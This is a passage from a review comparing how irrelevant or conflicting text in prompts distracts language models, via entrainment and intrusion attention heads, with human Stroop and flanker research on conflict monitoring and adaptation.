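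Distractors raise their own scores partly through contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that appears in its prompt, relevant or not. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found this effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models by putting a sentence or a random word before a factual question. When the question was where Greece is located, "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia", and the single word "Promotion" raised its own score. Such tokens typically became 10 to 100 times as probable, though most started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so the size of the effect depends on meaning even though random words also produce it.

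The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. They trained a mask to switch off heads, rewarding a larger margin and fewer heads switched off. For questions about capital cities, the mask switched off 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average scores on new questions of the same kind, where the distractor is another country's capital.

| Condition | Correct capital | Distracting capital | Margin |
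|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 |
| Distractor | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 |
| Distractor, 36 heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 |

The margin shrank only because the distractor gained support. The correct capital's score rose too, perhaps because the extra sentence made it clearer that the question wanted a capital. Switching off the heads removed the distractor's gain but not the correct capital's. The correct capital ranked first in all three conditions, so entrainment did not cause errors here. On other questions, a smaller gain for the distractor would be enough to cause an error. With a distractor present, the average margin on questions about the colour of a fruit's inside was only 0.97.

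These entrainment heads apparently promote related words as well as words copied from the prompt. In one example, the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about Nigeria's capital. Moscow became the fourth most likely answer and Berlin the second, although Berlin was not in the prompt. When the heads were turned off, Moscow fell to 68th and Berlin to 53rd.

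Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact and concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this with 19 kinds of fact. Of the 80 heads they selected using a mixture of all 19, an average of 33 also appeared in the set for a single kind of fact, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Switching off the shared set raised the margin by 1.46 times the amount the distractor had taken away, slightly more than the 1.40 for sets chosen for one kind of fact, and did less damage to ordinary factual recall.

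Most of the effect therefore seems to come from shared heads. But Zheng and Shi report only margins, so their results do not show whether those heads strengthen the distractor or weaken the target. They also counted only the prompts where the model initially preferred the right answer and the distractor cut the margin by at least 0.5, about three quarters of those tested.

Copying becomes less important in larger models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how much more likely a model was to produce a whole sentence when that sentence had appeared in its prompt, in 26 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. This effect shrank as models got larger, but the sentence's influence on other responses grew. Larger models may therefore be distracted mainly in ways other than copying.

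### How unrelated text weakens the right answer

Copying can explain why the sentence "Computers are useful" makes "computers" more likely, but not why the sentence lowers the score of "Berlin" as the capital of Germany. Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in five open models. The table shows how unrelated text changed the right answer's score and its margin over the highest-scoring alternative.

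| Model | Short statement: score | Short statement: margin | Long paragraph: score | Long paragraph: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |

Looking only at the right answer's score can make the harm seem much larger than it is. In Llama, that score fell by 1.45, but the strongest competitor's score fell too, so the right answer's odds dropped by only 24%. They would have dropped by 77% if the competitor's score had not changed. Long paragraphs did more damage, while short statements helped Qwen.

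Kukreja and colleagues followed the information through the models' layers:

- The components that process each token separately, called MLPs, add associated information to the vector for "Germany". The irrelevant sentence leaves this information practically unchanged, so the model has not lost the fact. The MLPs also add associations to the vector for "computers".
- Some heads copy words from the irrelevant text to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. When the researchers swapped the content at one position without changing the attention weights, the heads' output shifted towards the new word.
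- Other heads, which look for a plausible answer such as a city, mostly skip the irrelevant text. They gave it about 1% of their attention, compared with 19–27% for a correct answer stated in the prompt.

These steps show how distracting content reaches the last position, but they don't explain the loss of support for the right answer. The researchers therefore gave each head an intrusion score,

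score = average of a × max(0, S₀ − S₁),

where a is the head's attention to the irrelevant text, S₀ is its direct support for the right answer without that text, and S₁ is its support with it. The highest-scoring heads, which they call intrusion heads, are mostly in the later layers.

The researchers split each intrusion head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from the rest of the prompt. The part from the irrelevant text made distracting words more likely but had almost no direct effect on the right answer, "Berlin". The heads supported "Berlin" less because the part from the rest of the prompt became weaker.

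The heads' fixed total of attention only partly explains why their support for the right answer falls. In GPT-2 XL, the irrelevant text took 25 percentage points of attention, including 9 from the words that specify which fact to recall. In Llama, it took 9 points, but 8 of them came from the marker at the start of the text. Most of the drop in support from Llama's heads came from what they read from the last token, perhaps because earlier layers had already changed that token's vector.

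The intrusion heads account for only part of the drop in the right answer's score. The researchers replaced the output of 20 intrusion heads with their output from a run without the distractor. This restored 18% to 24% of the lost score in Llama and Mistral, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen heads. The restored share was larger in Pythia and GPT-2 XL, and the Qwen results were inconsistent.

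None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama were among the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. This is weak evidence that the two groups are separate, because randomly chosen groups of these sizes would overlap by only 0.7 heads on average. Comparing the intrusion heads with the shared entrainment heads would be more informative.

### Masking the intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues also tested a mask that stops chosen heads from reading the irrelevant text at the last position. Because attention weights must sum to one, each head then gives more weight to everything else. Suppose the irrelevant text received a share a of a head's attention and contributed P to its output, while everything else contributed U. The mask changes the output by

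−P + U × a/(1 − a).

With a = 0.2, the mask removes P, which suppresses the distractor, and makes U 25% larger, which amplifies everything else. The researchers tested these two effects separately. The table gives the change in the natural log of the right answer's probability after a long irrelevant paragraph, using a set of 20 heads.

| Model | Remove the distractor's part | Amplify the rest | Both |
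|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 |

Removing the distractor's part made the right answer slightly less likely in three of the five models. Amplifying the rest made it more likely in every model except Llama, where it made almost no difference. This loosely resembles the human preference for amplification, but most of the changes are tiny. The largest were in GPT-2 XL, where each operation made the right answer only about 32% more likely.

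The mask had a much bigger effect on longer tasks. The researchers used simple factual questions to choose about ten attention heads in each of four models, roughly 1% of the total, and then masked them. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across two sets of maths problems and two sets of questions about documents. On the maths problems of Shi and colleagues, for example, distractors lowered Llama's accuracy from 64% to 47%, and the mask raised it to 59%.

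But the benefit was uneven. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two passages, the mask raised accuracy by 20 to 34 points when the prompt contained eight irrelevant passages. With four, it changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points. It is also unclear why the mask helps so much, since masking ten heads in Llama raised the right answer's score on factual questions by only about 0.01. The heads may have more influence when distractors and answers are longer, but the analysis of factual questions does not show this.

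The mask is more useful as an experiment than as a practical remedy. Someone has to specify which text it should block, and if they already know which text is irrelevant, they could delete it instead. When a mask on 20 intrusion heads covered all the helpful and irrelevant text in a prompt, the right answer became less likely in three of the five models.

The researchers recovered far more of the lost accuracy, 97.6% on average, by replacing the model's entire vector at the last position with the one from a run without the distractor. They call this an oracle because the model must also process the clean prompt. They replaced the vector with only about two layers left to run, when it already contained most of the information needed for the answer. Near-complete recovery is therefore unsurprising and provides little evidence about where the damage began.

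Blocking whatever draws unusual attention can also do harm. Zhu and colleagues found that misspelled words attract more attention than correctly spelled ones, but reducing that attention lowered accuracy on maths problems by up to 31 points. A model still needs to read the misspelled words because they are part of the question. The researchers also gave models the attention pattern from a correctly spelled prompt while leaving the misspelled words in place. In Llama, this increased the accuracy lost to misspellings by 41%. Restoring the correct words' vectors recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both the vectors and the attention pattern recovered 71%.

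### When "doctor" means "forest"

In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) tests models with a distractor that suggests another answer, unlike the irrelevant sentence about computers. The conflict comes from habit, as in the Stroop task. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to give a word related to "doctor". The target is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word such as "class", which has no strong connection to either answer. The target and distractor are the same in both prompts, so the difference in margin between the prompts measures the interference.

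In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the margin fell from 16.8 in the control prompt to 8.0 in the conflict prompt. The model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital" in the conflict prompt, so an accuracy test would have missed the interference. The drop of 8.8 is unusually large, since the average drop in each of the 11 models was between 1.3 and 2.7.

Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the distractor when the prompt contained no new definition. After adjusting for word frequency, model size and other factors, each one-unit increase in this preference, measured on a log scale, was associated with 0.11 units more interference. This fits the 1990 network's prediction that stronger habits interfere more. But Wang found no clear relationship for definitions that reverse a word's meaning, such as "small means big", even though these most closely resemble the Stroop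 task.

Wang then used these reversed meanings to test what would restore the margin in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Wang copied internal values from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the defined word in the question. This restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin. In a second version, the values for the new meaning came from a different item. The table shows how each patch changed the scores.

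| Model | Same item: target | Same item: distractor | Different item: target | Different item: distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.39 | −3.13 | −12.79 | −5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −6.97 | −11.05 | −16.48 | −13.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | −3.72 | −8.04 | −6.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | −1.78 | −5.60 | −16.92 | −8.03 |
| OLMo-1B | −1.38 | −3.41 | −7.68 | −5.50 |

Both patches lowered the distractor's score, and the second lowered it more. But the second patch lowered the target's score by even more than the distractor's, so the margin between them ended up smaller than before the patch.

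The second patch may have failed because values from a different item usually represent a different target word. The patch may therefore have replaced "big" with something like "cold". Wang notes that a fairer test would take the values from another item with the same target.

The successful patch seems to work more by suppressing the distractor than by amplifying the target. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, it lowered the distractor's score by 3.7 and left the target's almost unchanged. Similarly, in the capital-city tests, the distractor was a possible answer, and switching off the entrainment heads lowered its score. The harm may therefore depend on the kind of distractor. A competing answer mainly gains support, while unrelated text can weaken support for the right answer without offering an alternative. Testing both kinds of distractor on the same questions and models would show whether this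 distinction holds.

### How far the likeness to people goes

These models resemble the 1990 network only in function. In both, signals compete to determine the answer, and stronger habits often cause more interference. But amplifying the network's colour pathway leaves its word pathway unchanged, whereas in an attention head, amplification and suppression normally happen together. These studies also found no equivalent of the network's task unit, which makes a whole pathway more responsive. Niu and colleagues say that the term "contextual entrainment" does not imply any similarity to human cognition.

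The experiments also differ in that Egner and Hirsch observed how people's brains adjusted after conflict, while the researchers in the model experiments made the adjustments themselves by masking heads or replacing internal values. A successful intervention shows that a change at that point can restore the answer, but not that the model ever makes such a change on its own. The conflict-sensitive features that Hu found in a vision-language model are more relevant to whether models do this.

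Nearly all the evidence about mechanisms comes from open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It shows that transformers can be distracted in these ways, but not how much each mechanism matters in frontier models. Wang found less interference in larger and instruction-tuned models, but large models can still be distracted. Kukreja and colleagues tested models on maths problems, scoring only the first token of each answer. Distractors lowered accuracy from 58% to 41% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 90% to 84% in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

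Further training can also change which heads matter. Only six of the ten heads selected for masking were the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which share an architecture. A list of heads from one model is therefore unlikely to work unchanged in another.

Outside researchers can test the behaviour of closed models but cannot inspect their attention heads. Zhu and colleagues found that when one word in ten contained a typing error, the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning fell from 91% to 82% on four sets of questions. This result does not show whether the errors divert the model's attention as they do in the smaller models. Developers with access to its internal values could find out by repeating the attention and patching experiments.

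## Detecting conflict and adjusting to it

In the 1990 network, researchers set how strongly the task units favour the colour pathway. People resist a distractor better just after dealing with another one, so they seem to change this setting themselves. In 2001, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues proposed the theory of conflict monitoring to explain this, and it became one of the most popular theories in cognitive psychology. If language models adjusted in the same way, one distractor in a prompt would make them less vulnerable to the next.

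### The control loop

According to the theory, the brain only has to measure how strongly incompatible responses are active at the same time, without identifying the distractor. In Blais and colleagues' account, the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds to this competition. The prefrontal cortex then strengthens the current goal, which reduces conflict on the next trial.

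Botvinick and colleagues added this loop to the two-pathway Stroop network. They measured conflict as an energy, using a formula that Hopfield had published in 1982:

E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼwᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of response unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j. Competing responses inhibit each other, so the weights are negative and the energy is positive. Blais and colleagues set every weight to −1 and counted each pair once. For two responses, this leaves

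E = a₁a₂.

The product is large only when both responses are active. One strong response with no rival produces almost no conflict.

A second formula turns the energy on trial t into the amount of control on the next trial:

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β).

The constants α and β put the energy on a useful scale. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old level of control carries over. The table shows the calculation for two short sequences with λ = 0.5, α = 5, β = 2 and an initial control of 3. The second trial is incongruent in both sequences. The constants and activations are invented for illustration.

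| Step | Congruent first trial | Incongruent first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on trial 1 (correct, wrong) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Energy on trial 1 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Control on trial 2 | 2.73 | 3.55 |
| Activations on trial 2 (correct, wrong) | 0.7, 0.65 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Energy on trial 2 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Control on trial 3 | 3.50 | 3.58 |

The incongruent first trial raises control, so the wrong response is weaker on the second trial. By the third trial the two sequences have almost the same level of control, because the most recent trial counts for half.

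In the version by Blais and colleagues, C is the weight between the task unit and the colour pathway's middle units, and it must stay between 2.3 and 4.0. The middle units start with a net input of about −4. If the ink again adds 2 to one of them and subtracts 2 from another, their activations differ by 0.75 when C is 3.55 and by 0.64 when C is 2.73, so the earlier conflict has made the colour signal about 17% stronger.

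Botvinick and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to simulate the influence of the previous trial and to 0.95 to simulate the effect of a whole list. At 0.95, the same incongruent trial would raise control only from 3 to 3.06, so control would depend on how common conflict had been over many trials. This is how the theory explains why the Stroop effect grows when most trials are congruent.

### The evidence from people

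Gratton, Coles and Donchin reported the main behavioural evidence in 1992, nine years before the theory. As *Strategic attention to memory* recounts, they found that flankers interfered more after a congruent trial than after an incongruent one. Researchers call this the Gratton effect, the congruency sequence effect or conflict adaptation, although "conflict adaptation" assumes an explanation. Janczyk and colleagues note that others have replicated the effect many times in several conflict tasks. In the Simon task, the congruency effect sometimes reverses after an incongruent trial.

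Brain imaging supplied the other main evidence. In the simulations, conflict was higher on incongruent trials than on neutral or congruent ones, and many imaging studies found the same pattern of activity in the anterior cingulate during Stroop tasks. But incongruent trials are also slower and harder, so the activity could reflect general difficulty. The pattern also does not show that this activity causes the adjustment on the next trial.

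### Sequence effects without conflict monitoring

The Gratton effect could arise even if people never adjusted their attention. One alternative explanation is that different sequences of trials repeat different features. In *Contingency and congruency switch in the congruency sequence effect*, Schmidt (2014) credits this explanation to Mayr and colleagues (2003) and Hommel and colleagues (2004).

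In a Stroop task with only two colours, an incongruent trial that follows RED in red ink must repeat either the word or the ink, but not both. An incongruent trial that follows RED in blue ink repeats both or neither. Repeating just one feature can slow people down, because it brings back a memory of the previous trial, when that feature was paired with a different word or ink.

If congruent trials take 600 milliseconds, incongruent trials 660 and a partial repetition adds 30, a sequence effect appears with no change in control:

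| Previous trial | Congruent trial | Incongruent trial | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 600 | 660 + 30 = 690 | 90 |
| Incongruent | 600 + 30 = 630 | 660 | 30 |

Researchers can avoid repetitions by using more colours, but this can introduce another problem. *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects* explains that with four colours, random pairing would make only 25% of trials congruent. Most researchers keep the figure at 50%. The word RED then appears in red ink half the time and in each other colour a sixth of the time, which makes "red" three times as likely as any other response. Psychologists call such a link between a word and a response a contingency, and people learn and use these links. After an incongruent trial, they may rely less on the word because it has just predicted the wrong response, rather than because two responses competed.

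Schmidt adds a third possibility, that switching between congruent and incongruent trials may itself take extra time. This would produce the same pattern as the 30-millisecond slowdown in the table.

Researchers can exclude repetitions and contingencies by alternating between two pairs of colours. Odd trials might use only red and blue, and even trials only green and yellow. No word or colour then appears twice in a row, and each word can appear equally often in both inks of its pair. *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0* (Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues, 2014) controlled for both problems in a colour-word Stroop task, a picture-word Stroop task and a flanker task, and the sequence effect could still appear in all three. *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds* (Schmidt and Weissman, 2014) found a robust effect in two experiments in which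 the distractor came before the target. That result is especially persuasive because Schmidt is one of the theory's main critics.

These designs cannot easily rule out the possibility that switching between trial types itself worsens performance, because a congruent trial followed by an incongruent one is always a switch. Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche also warn in *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?* (2015) that conflict experiments usually contain patterns in frequency, order or timing that people could learn without monitoring conflict.

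*A spatial version of the Stroop task* describes a design that Braem and colleagues recommended in 2019 for studying the effects of a whole list. Researchers divide the stimuli into inducer items and diagnostic items. The inducer items are mostly congruent in one list and mostly incongruent in the other. The diagnostic items have the same proportion of congruent trials in both lists, so a difference between lists in how people respond to them cannot come from learning about those particular items.

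*Focusing on conflict in item-specific adaptive control* used diagnostic items to test whether people adjust to individual targets. Some targets usually came with neutral distractors and others with incongruent ones. People were slower on incongruent trials, but not on neutral trials, when the target usually came with neutral distractors. Neither contingencies nor item frequency could explain the result.

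The effect in people therefore probably has several sources. Egner (2014), in *Creatures of habit (and control)*, treats it as a combination of several levels of learning, from links between particular features to more abstract adjustments of control. A brain study by Huang, Ritz and Jiang (2026), *Adaptive behavior is guided by integrated representations of controlled and non-controlled information*, fits this view. The brain encoded controlled and non-controlled information at the same time in partly overlapping patterns, and the strengths of the two encodings together predicted performance.

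### What people adjust

The original model strengthens the whole colour pathway after conflict, which is too general to explain differences between items in the same list. Jacoby and colleagues (2003) made some items mostly congruent and others mostly incongruent within a single list, and the Stroop effect was larger for the mostly congruent items. When Blais and colleagues simulated this experiment with control acting on the whole pathway, the Stroop effect was about 164 processing cycles for both kinds of item. When control acted on one colour at a time, the effect was 191.5 cycles for mostly congruent items and 161.3 for mostly incongruent ones. But contingency learning could also contribute to this effect in people.

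People can also adjust to one source of distraction without adjusting to others. In *Control Adaptation through Selective Suppression of Multidimensional Distractors*, Gheza, Zalabak and Kool (2024) asked 104 people to respond to the colour, shape, edge or motion of objects while the other three features acted as distractors. After shape caused conflict, for instance, people resisted shape better but showed little sign of resisting the other features better. The researchers could reproduce this in a network only by giving it a separate conflict monitor for each distractor.

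Schmidt (2019) points out that the theory leaves open whether control strengthens the target, weakens the distractor or does both. In a second experiment, Gheza and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity from 26 people. Frequent conflict did not significantly change how the brain represented the target, but it prevented traces of the distractors from appearing around the time of the response. This suggests that control weakens the distractor, whereas Egner and Hirsch's study of faces and names found that it strengthens the target. The two tasks may call for different adjustments.

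### A second word after a clash

Hu tested for conflict adaptation in 13 open models from four families by showing them two coloured words in one image. Hu prompted each model to name both ink colours in order and not to read the words. Each word was either congruent or incongruent, which gave 630 combinations for each of two arrangements, side by side and one above the other.

Hu measured the log probability that each model gave to the second ink colour, rather than accuracy, which was often near 100%. When the second word was incongruent, 12 of the 13 models favoured the correct answer more if the first word had also been incongruent. If each model had an independent 50% chance of showing this difference, at least 12 would show it in only about one in 600 experiments. Models from the same family are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

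Only the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 VL showed the opposite pattern. Hu suspects the task was too easy for it, because it scored 100% in all conditions. But the 32-billion-parameter version also scored 100% and showed the usual pattern, so perfect accuracy alone cannot explain the reversal.

Two of the alternative explanations for the human effect do not apply here. No two words in an image shared a colour, either as a word or as an ink, which rules out repeated features. If each image came in a fresh prompt, as is usual, the models also could not have learned contingencies during the experiment, because their parameters stayed fixed. The effect could still come from difficulty in switching from a congruent word to an incongruent one.

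The main comparison also covers only half of the human effect. If CI stands for a congruent first word followed by an incongruent second one, and the other pairs of letters follow the same rule, then

conflict adaptation = (CC − CI) − (IC − II),

where each pair stands for the average score on the second word. Hu's conclusion rests on II being higher than CI. If an incongruent first word helped equally with every kind of second word, II would be higher but the congruency effect would be unchanged.

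### Whether a clash clarifies the task

A clashing first word may help simply by showing the model what to do. If the first word is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only naming the ink, whereas the answer "red" to RED in red ink fits both naming the ink and reading the word. By the second word, the first answer is part of the model's input and can serve as a worked example. Hu acknowledges that this may partly explain the results.

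Hu's instructions were explicit, but explicit instructions do not always determine how a model answers. In Teker and colleagues' tests, rewording the request greatly changed one model's accuracy. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026) studied conflicts between instructions and patterns in the prompt. All the models eventually switched from following the instruction to following the pattern, though at different points, and reasoning did not eliminate the switch. A pattern that agrees with the instruction could plausibly help a model follow the instruction. People in Stroop experiments normally know the task before the measured trials begin, so an example would help them much less.

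Using a row of Xs as the first item could separate the two explanations. XXXX in blue ink causes no conflict between colour names, but the answer "blue" still shows that the task is to name the ink colour.

| First item | Causes conflict | Shows that the ink is the answer | Next clashing word, if conflict matters | Next clashing word, if clarity matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED in red | No | No | Baseline | Baseline |
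| XXXX in blue | No | Yes | About the same | Better |
| RED in blue | Yes | Yes | Better | Better |

Another approach would be to make the task clear before the comparison begins. Every prompt could open with the same clashing words and their correct answers, and only the last item before the test would vary. If the advantage disappeared, the likely explanation would be that clashing items help by clarifying the task. If it remained, the most recent item would have an effect beyond that of the opening examples, though this could be because another clashing item is also another useful example. Researchers would still need the XXXX condition to separate these explanations.

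A decisive test would combine these controls. It would avoid repeating colours, include both congruent and incongruent second words, and give every model the correct answer to the first item so that a mistake there could not affect the second. Researchers would need to choose the measure in advance, because two conditions can differ in log probability but not noticeably in accuracy when both accuracy scores are close to 100%. Giving people the same examples and then the same sequences would add a human comparison, which Hu's study lacks.

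### Longer lists

Patel and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from their lists of up to 40 words. Their abstract, as Neuroscience News reprints it, attributes the models' collapse to a failure to raise control "under rising interference". But conflict adaptation is an improvement in performance on the item after a clash, and a drop in accuracy as lists get longer does not show that it was absent. A direct test would compare clashing words that follow a match with those that follow a clash, at the same position in the list.

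The two results are compatible. A model could benefit slightly from each clash while losing track of the instruction for another reason, and the loss could outweigh the benefit after ten words. Hu's images had only two words, so the models had little opportunity to lose track. Hu also tested open models and measured small changes in probability, many of which would not change an answer, while Patel and colleagues tested closed models and counted correct answers.

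The same process could produce both results. If a model treats its earlier answers as examples, a correct answer to a clashing word makes it more likely to keep naming inks, while a mistake makes it more likely to keep reading. Under conflict monitoring, control should instead increase even after a mistake on a clashing word, as long as both responses were active and competing. Researchers could test these predictions by inserting a right or wrong answer into the model's history and measuring its answer to the next word.

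The near-zero accuracy on clashing words in the mixed lists has the same two possible explanations as Hu's result. The matching words may have relaxed control, as conflict monitoring would predict, or they may have given the model examples consistent with reading the words.

### A signal that exists and a signal that the model uses

Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities can calculate something like the energy in the theory by multiplying the probabilities of competing answers. If "blue" has a probability of 0.50 and "red" 0.48, the product is 0.24. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01, it is about 0.01. Software outside the model could act on this number, but we can't tell from the number alone whether the model itself does.

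A transformer also has limited means of passing a conflict signal on to later steps. When it outputs "blue", the next step receives the same token whether "blue" won narrowly or easily. The model can still attend to the vectors it computed at earlier positions, which may contain traces of the competition, but information from one layer can reach only higher layers at later positions. A conflict signal that first appears in layer 24 therefore cannot change how layer 10 processes the next colour unless it first affects the model's output. In the human theory, the signal returns to the task units and changes processing from an early stage.

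Hu looked for such a signal in InternVL 3.5 4B. A tool called a transcoder broke the activity of the model's layers into separate features, and Hu grouped features that were active together. One group in layers 24 and 25 was more active when the first word clashed. Hu had selected the group by comparing images with clashing and matching first words, so this difference alone is weak evidence that its function is to measure conflict. Setting the group's activity to zero had a large effect on the answers to a clashing second word:

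| First word | Stroop errors before removal | Stroop errors after removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% | 3.4 times |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% | 8.3 times |

The model evidently needs these features to name the ink color of a clashing word. If they also produced the adaptation, removing them should have made the error rates in the two rows similar, but the gap grew from 15 to 38 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates did fall, from 7 to 2.8, so the features may account for part of the adaptation.

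In this respect, the group behaves more like the task units of the 1990 network than like a conflict monitor. Weakening the task units would also cause errors on clashing words but not on matching ones, because the word pathway gives the right answer when word and ink agree. General damage to the model could produce a similar pattern for the same reason. The features were active in many unrelated contexts and had no clear interpretation, and after they were removed the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour. Hu does not report removing equally active features that did not respond to conflict, a comparison that would help rule out general damage.

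A conflict can be detectable inside a model even when the model answers incorrectly. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), models predicted the output of programs that contained either a helpful or a misleading cue. Misleading cues lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many wrong answers matched the cue. Activation patching showed that information about the conflict entered at the altered part of the program, appeared at some later tokens and built up where the model generated its answer. This information may only be the misleading cue being passed to the output. To work as a monitor, it would have to indicate that two answers were competing and increase the influence of the correct one.

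Models have some access to their own internal activity. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences labeled by whether each had produced high or low activity along a chosen direction inside the model. The models learned to predict the label of a new sentence and to write sentences that shifted the activity up or down. They did better when they had more examples and when the direction had a clear meaning. Their predictions were still much less accurate than the internal activity would have allowed, so a signal can be present without the model being able to report it.

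Those directions were unrelated to conflict between responses. Applying the method to Hu's features would show whether a model can report their activity, but a model could also use a conflict signal that it cannot report. A more direct test would be to raise the features' activity after a matching first word to the level normally seen after a clashing one. If the features carry a signal that the model uses to adjust, it should then name the ink color of the next clashing word more reliably, even though the prompt contains no earlier conflict or helpful example.

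## Whether more thinking overcomes distraction

People overcome most distractors if they take a fraction of a second longer to respond. The two substitutes for response time in language models are the model's size and the length of the reasoning it writes before answering. Larger models usually handle conflict better. Longer reasoning has mixed effects and can lead a model back to a distractor it would otherwise have ignored.

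### Fast errors and slower recoveries in people

People are least accurate on incongruent trials when they respond fastest. Researchers trace this with a conditional accuracy function, sorting responses into bins by response time and computing the accuracy in each.

Stins, Polderman and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional accuracy in response interference tasks*, measured how accuracy varied with response time in 137 twelve-year-olds on an arrow flanker task and a Simon task. In the flanker task, the fastest responses (300 to 400 milliseconds) were only 26.2% correct on incongruent trials that followed a congruent one. Guessing would give 50%, so the children were often following the flankers. By about 600 milliseconds, accuracy was nearly perfect. In the Simon task, even the fastest responses did not fall significantly below chance.

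Gratton, Coles and Donchin explained the flanker pattern with two phases of processing. People first take in all the arrows at once, and the four flankers outweigh the one target in the middle. People then focus on the target. If they respond before this second phase, they follow the flankers.

A weakness of this method is that people choose when to respond. Only 42 children contributed to the 26.2% figure, because few responses were that fast. Servant, Gajdos and Davranche (2017), in *ELF*, argue that conditional accuracy functions can misrepresent how strongly a distractor captures responses, and prefer to measure the share of all errors that occurs among the fastest responses.

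The forced-response method lets the experimenter control the timing. In *The forced-response method*, Lee, Sellers and colleagues (2025) had 126 adults respond exactly at the end of a two-second countdown. The arrows appeared at an unpredictable moment during the last second, so people sometimes had almost no time to process them. According to Wang and colleagues, people can't do the task with less than about 200 milliseconds to process the arrows, follow the flankers for the next 200 or so, and then recover. Poth had found the same temporary dip below chance in *Urgency forces stimulus-driven action by overcoming cognitive control* (2021).

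The dip depends on the distractor having a head start. Krause and Poth (2025), in *Urgency overpowers cognitive control by amplifying cognitive processing asymmetries*, found no dip when the flankers were colours or letters, which people process no faster than the target. The dip returned when the letter flankers appeared 120 milliseconds before the target. Each experiment had only six participants, but each completed more than 5,000 trials. In a commentary also titled *The forced-response method*, Poth and Krause (2025) caution that time pressure may make people unusually alert, so the method may not capture exactly what happens in ordinary tasks.

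Time can also help people because the distractor's influence fades. *Conflict resolution in the Eriksen flanker task* (Hübner and Töbel, 2019) found that when the flankers appeared well before the target, the congruency effect shrank as responses got slower, and sometimes reversed. A distractor in a prompt does not naturally fade this way, because the model can read it again at every step of its reasoning.

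### The payoff and cost of control

If slowing down and concentrating prevents errors, people could do it on every trial. The theory of the expected value of control, which Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed in 2013, explains why they don't. Control is costly, so the brain chooses the kind and amount that offers the best return:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × value(outcome) − cost(signal).

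The signal is a possible setting of control, such as attending strongly to the ink colour, and the state is the current situation. The sum is over the possible outcomes, whose value includes both immediate and later rewards. According to the theory, this calculation happens in the anterior cingulate cortex, the area that detects conflict in conflict monitoring theory.

The table gives an invented example in which a correct answer earns 10 points and an error earns nothing.

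| Control | Cost | Chance of success, congruent | Value, congruent | Chance of success, incongruent | Value, incongruent | Value, incongruent, reward doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% | **9.5** | 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Low | 1 | 97% | 8.7 | 80% | **7.0** | 15.0 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 98% | 7.3 | 92% | 6.7 | **15.9** |
| High | 5 | 98% | 4.8 | 96% | 4.6 | 14.2 |

The best choice is no extra control on congruent trials, a little on incongruent ones, and more when the reward doubles. Conflict therefore raises effort only when the effort improves the outcome enough to justify it. If a task were so hard that control made no difference, the best choice would again be no extra control.

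### Model size as a substitute for time

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark from Stroop and flanker tasks, harder "squared" versions of both, and photo-realistic images with conflicting labels or settings, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". They report 4,410 tasks in total, but their own counts add up to 4,410 for the realistic images alone and 7,142 with the classic tasks.

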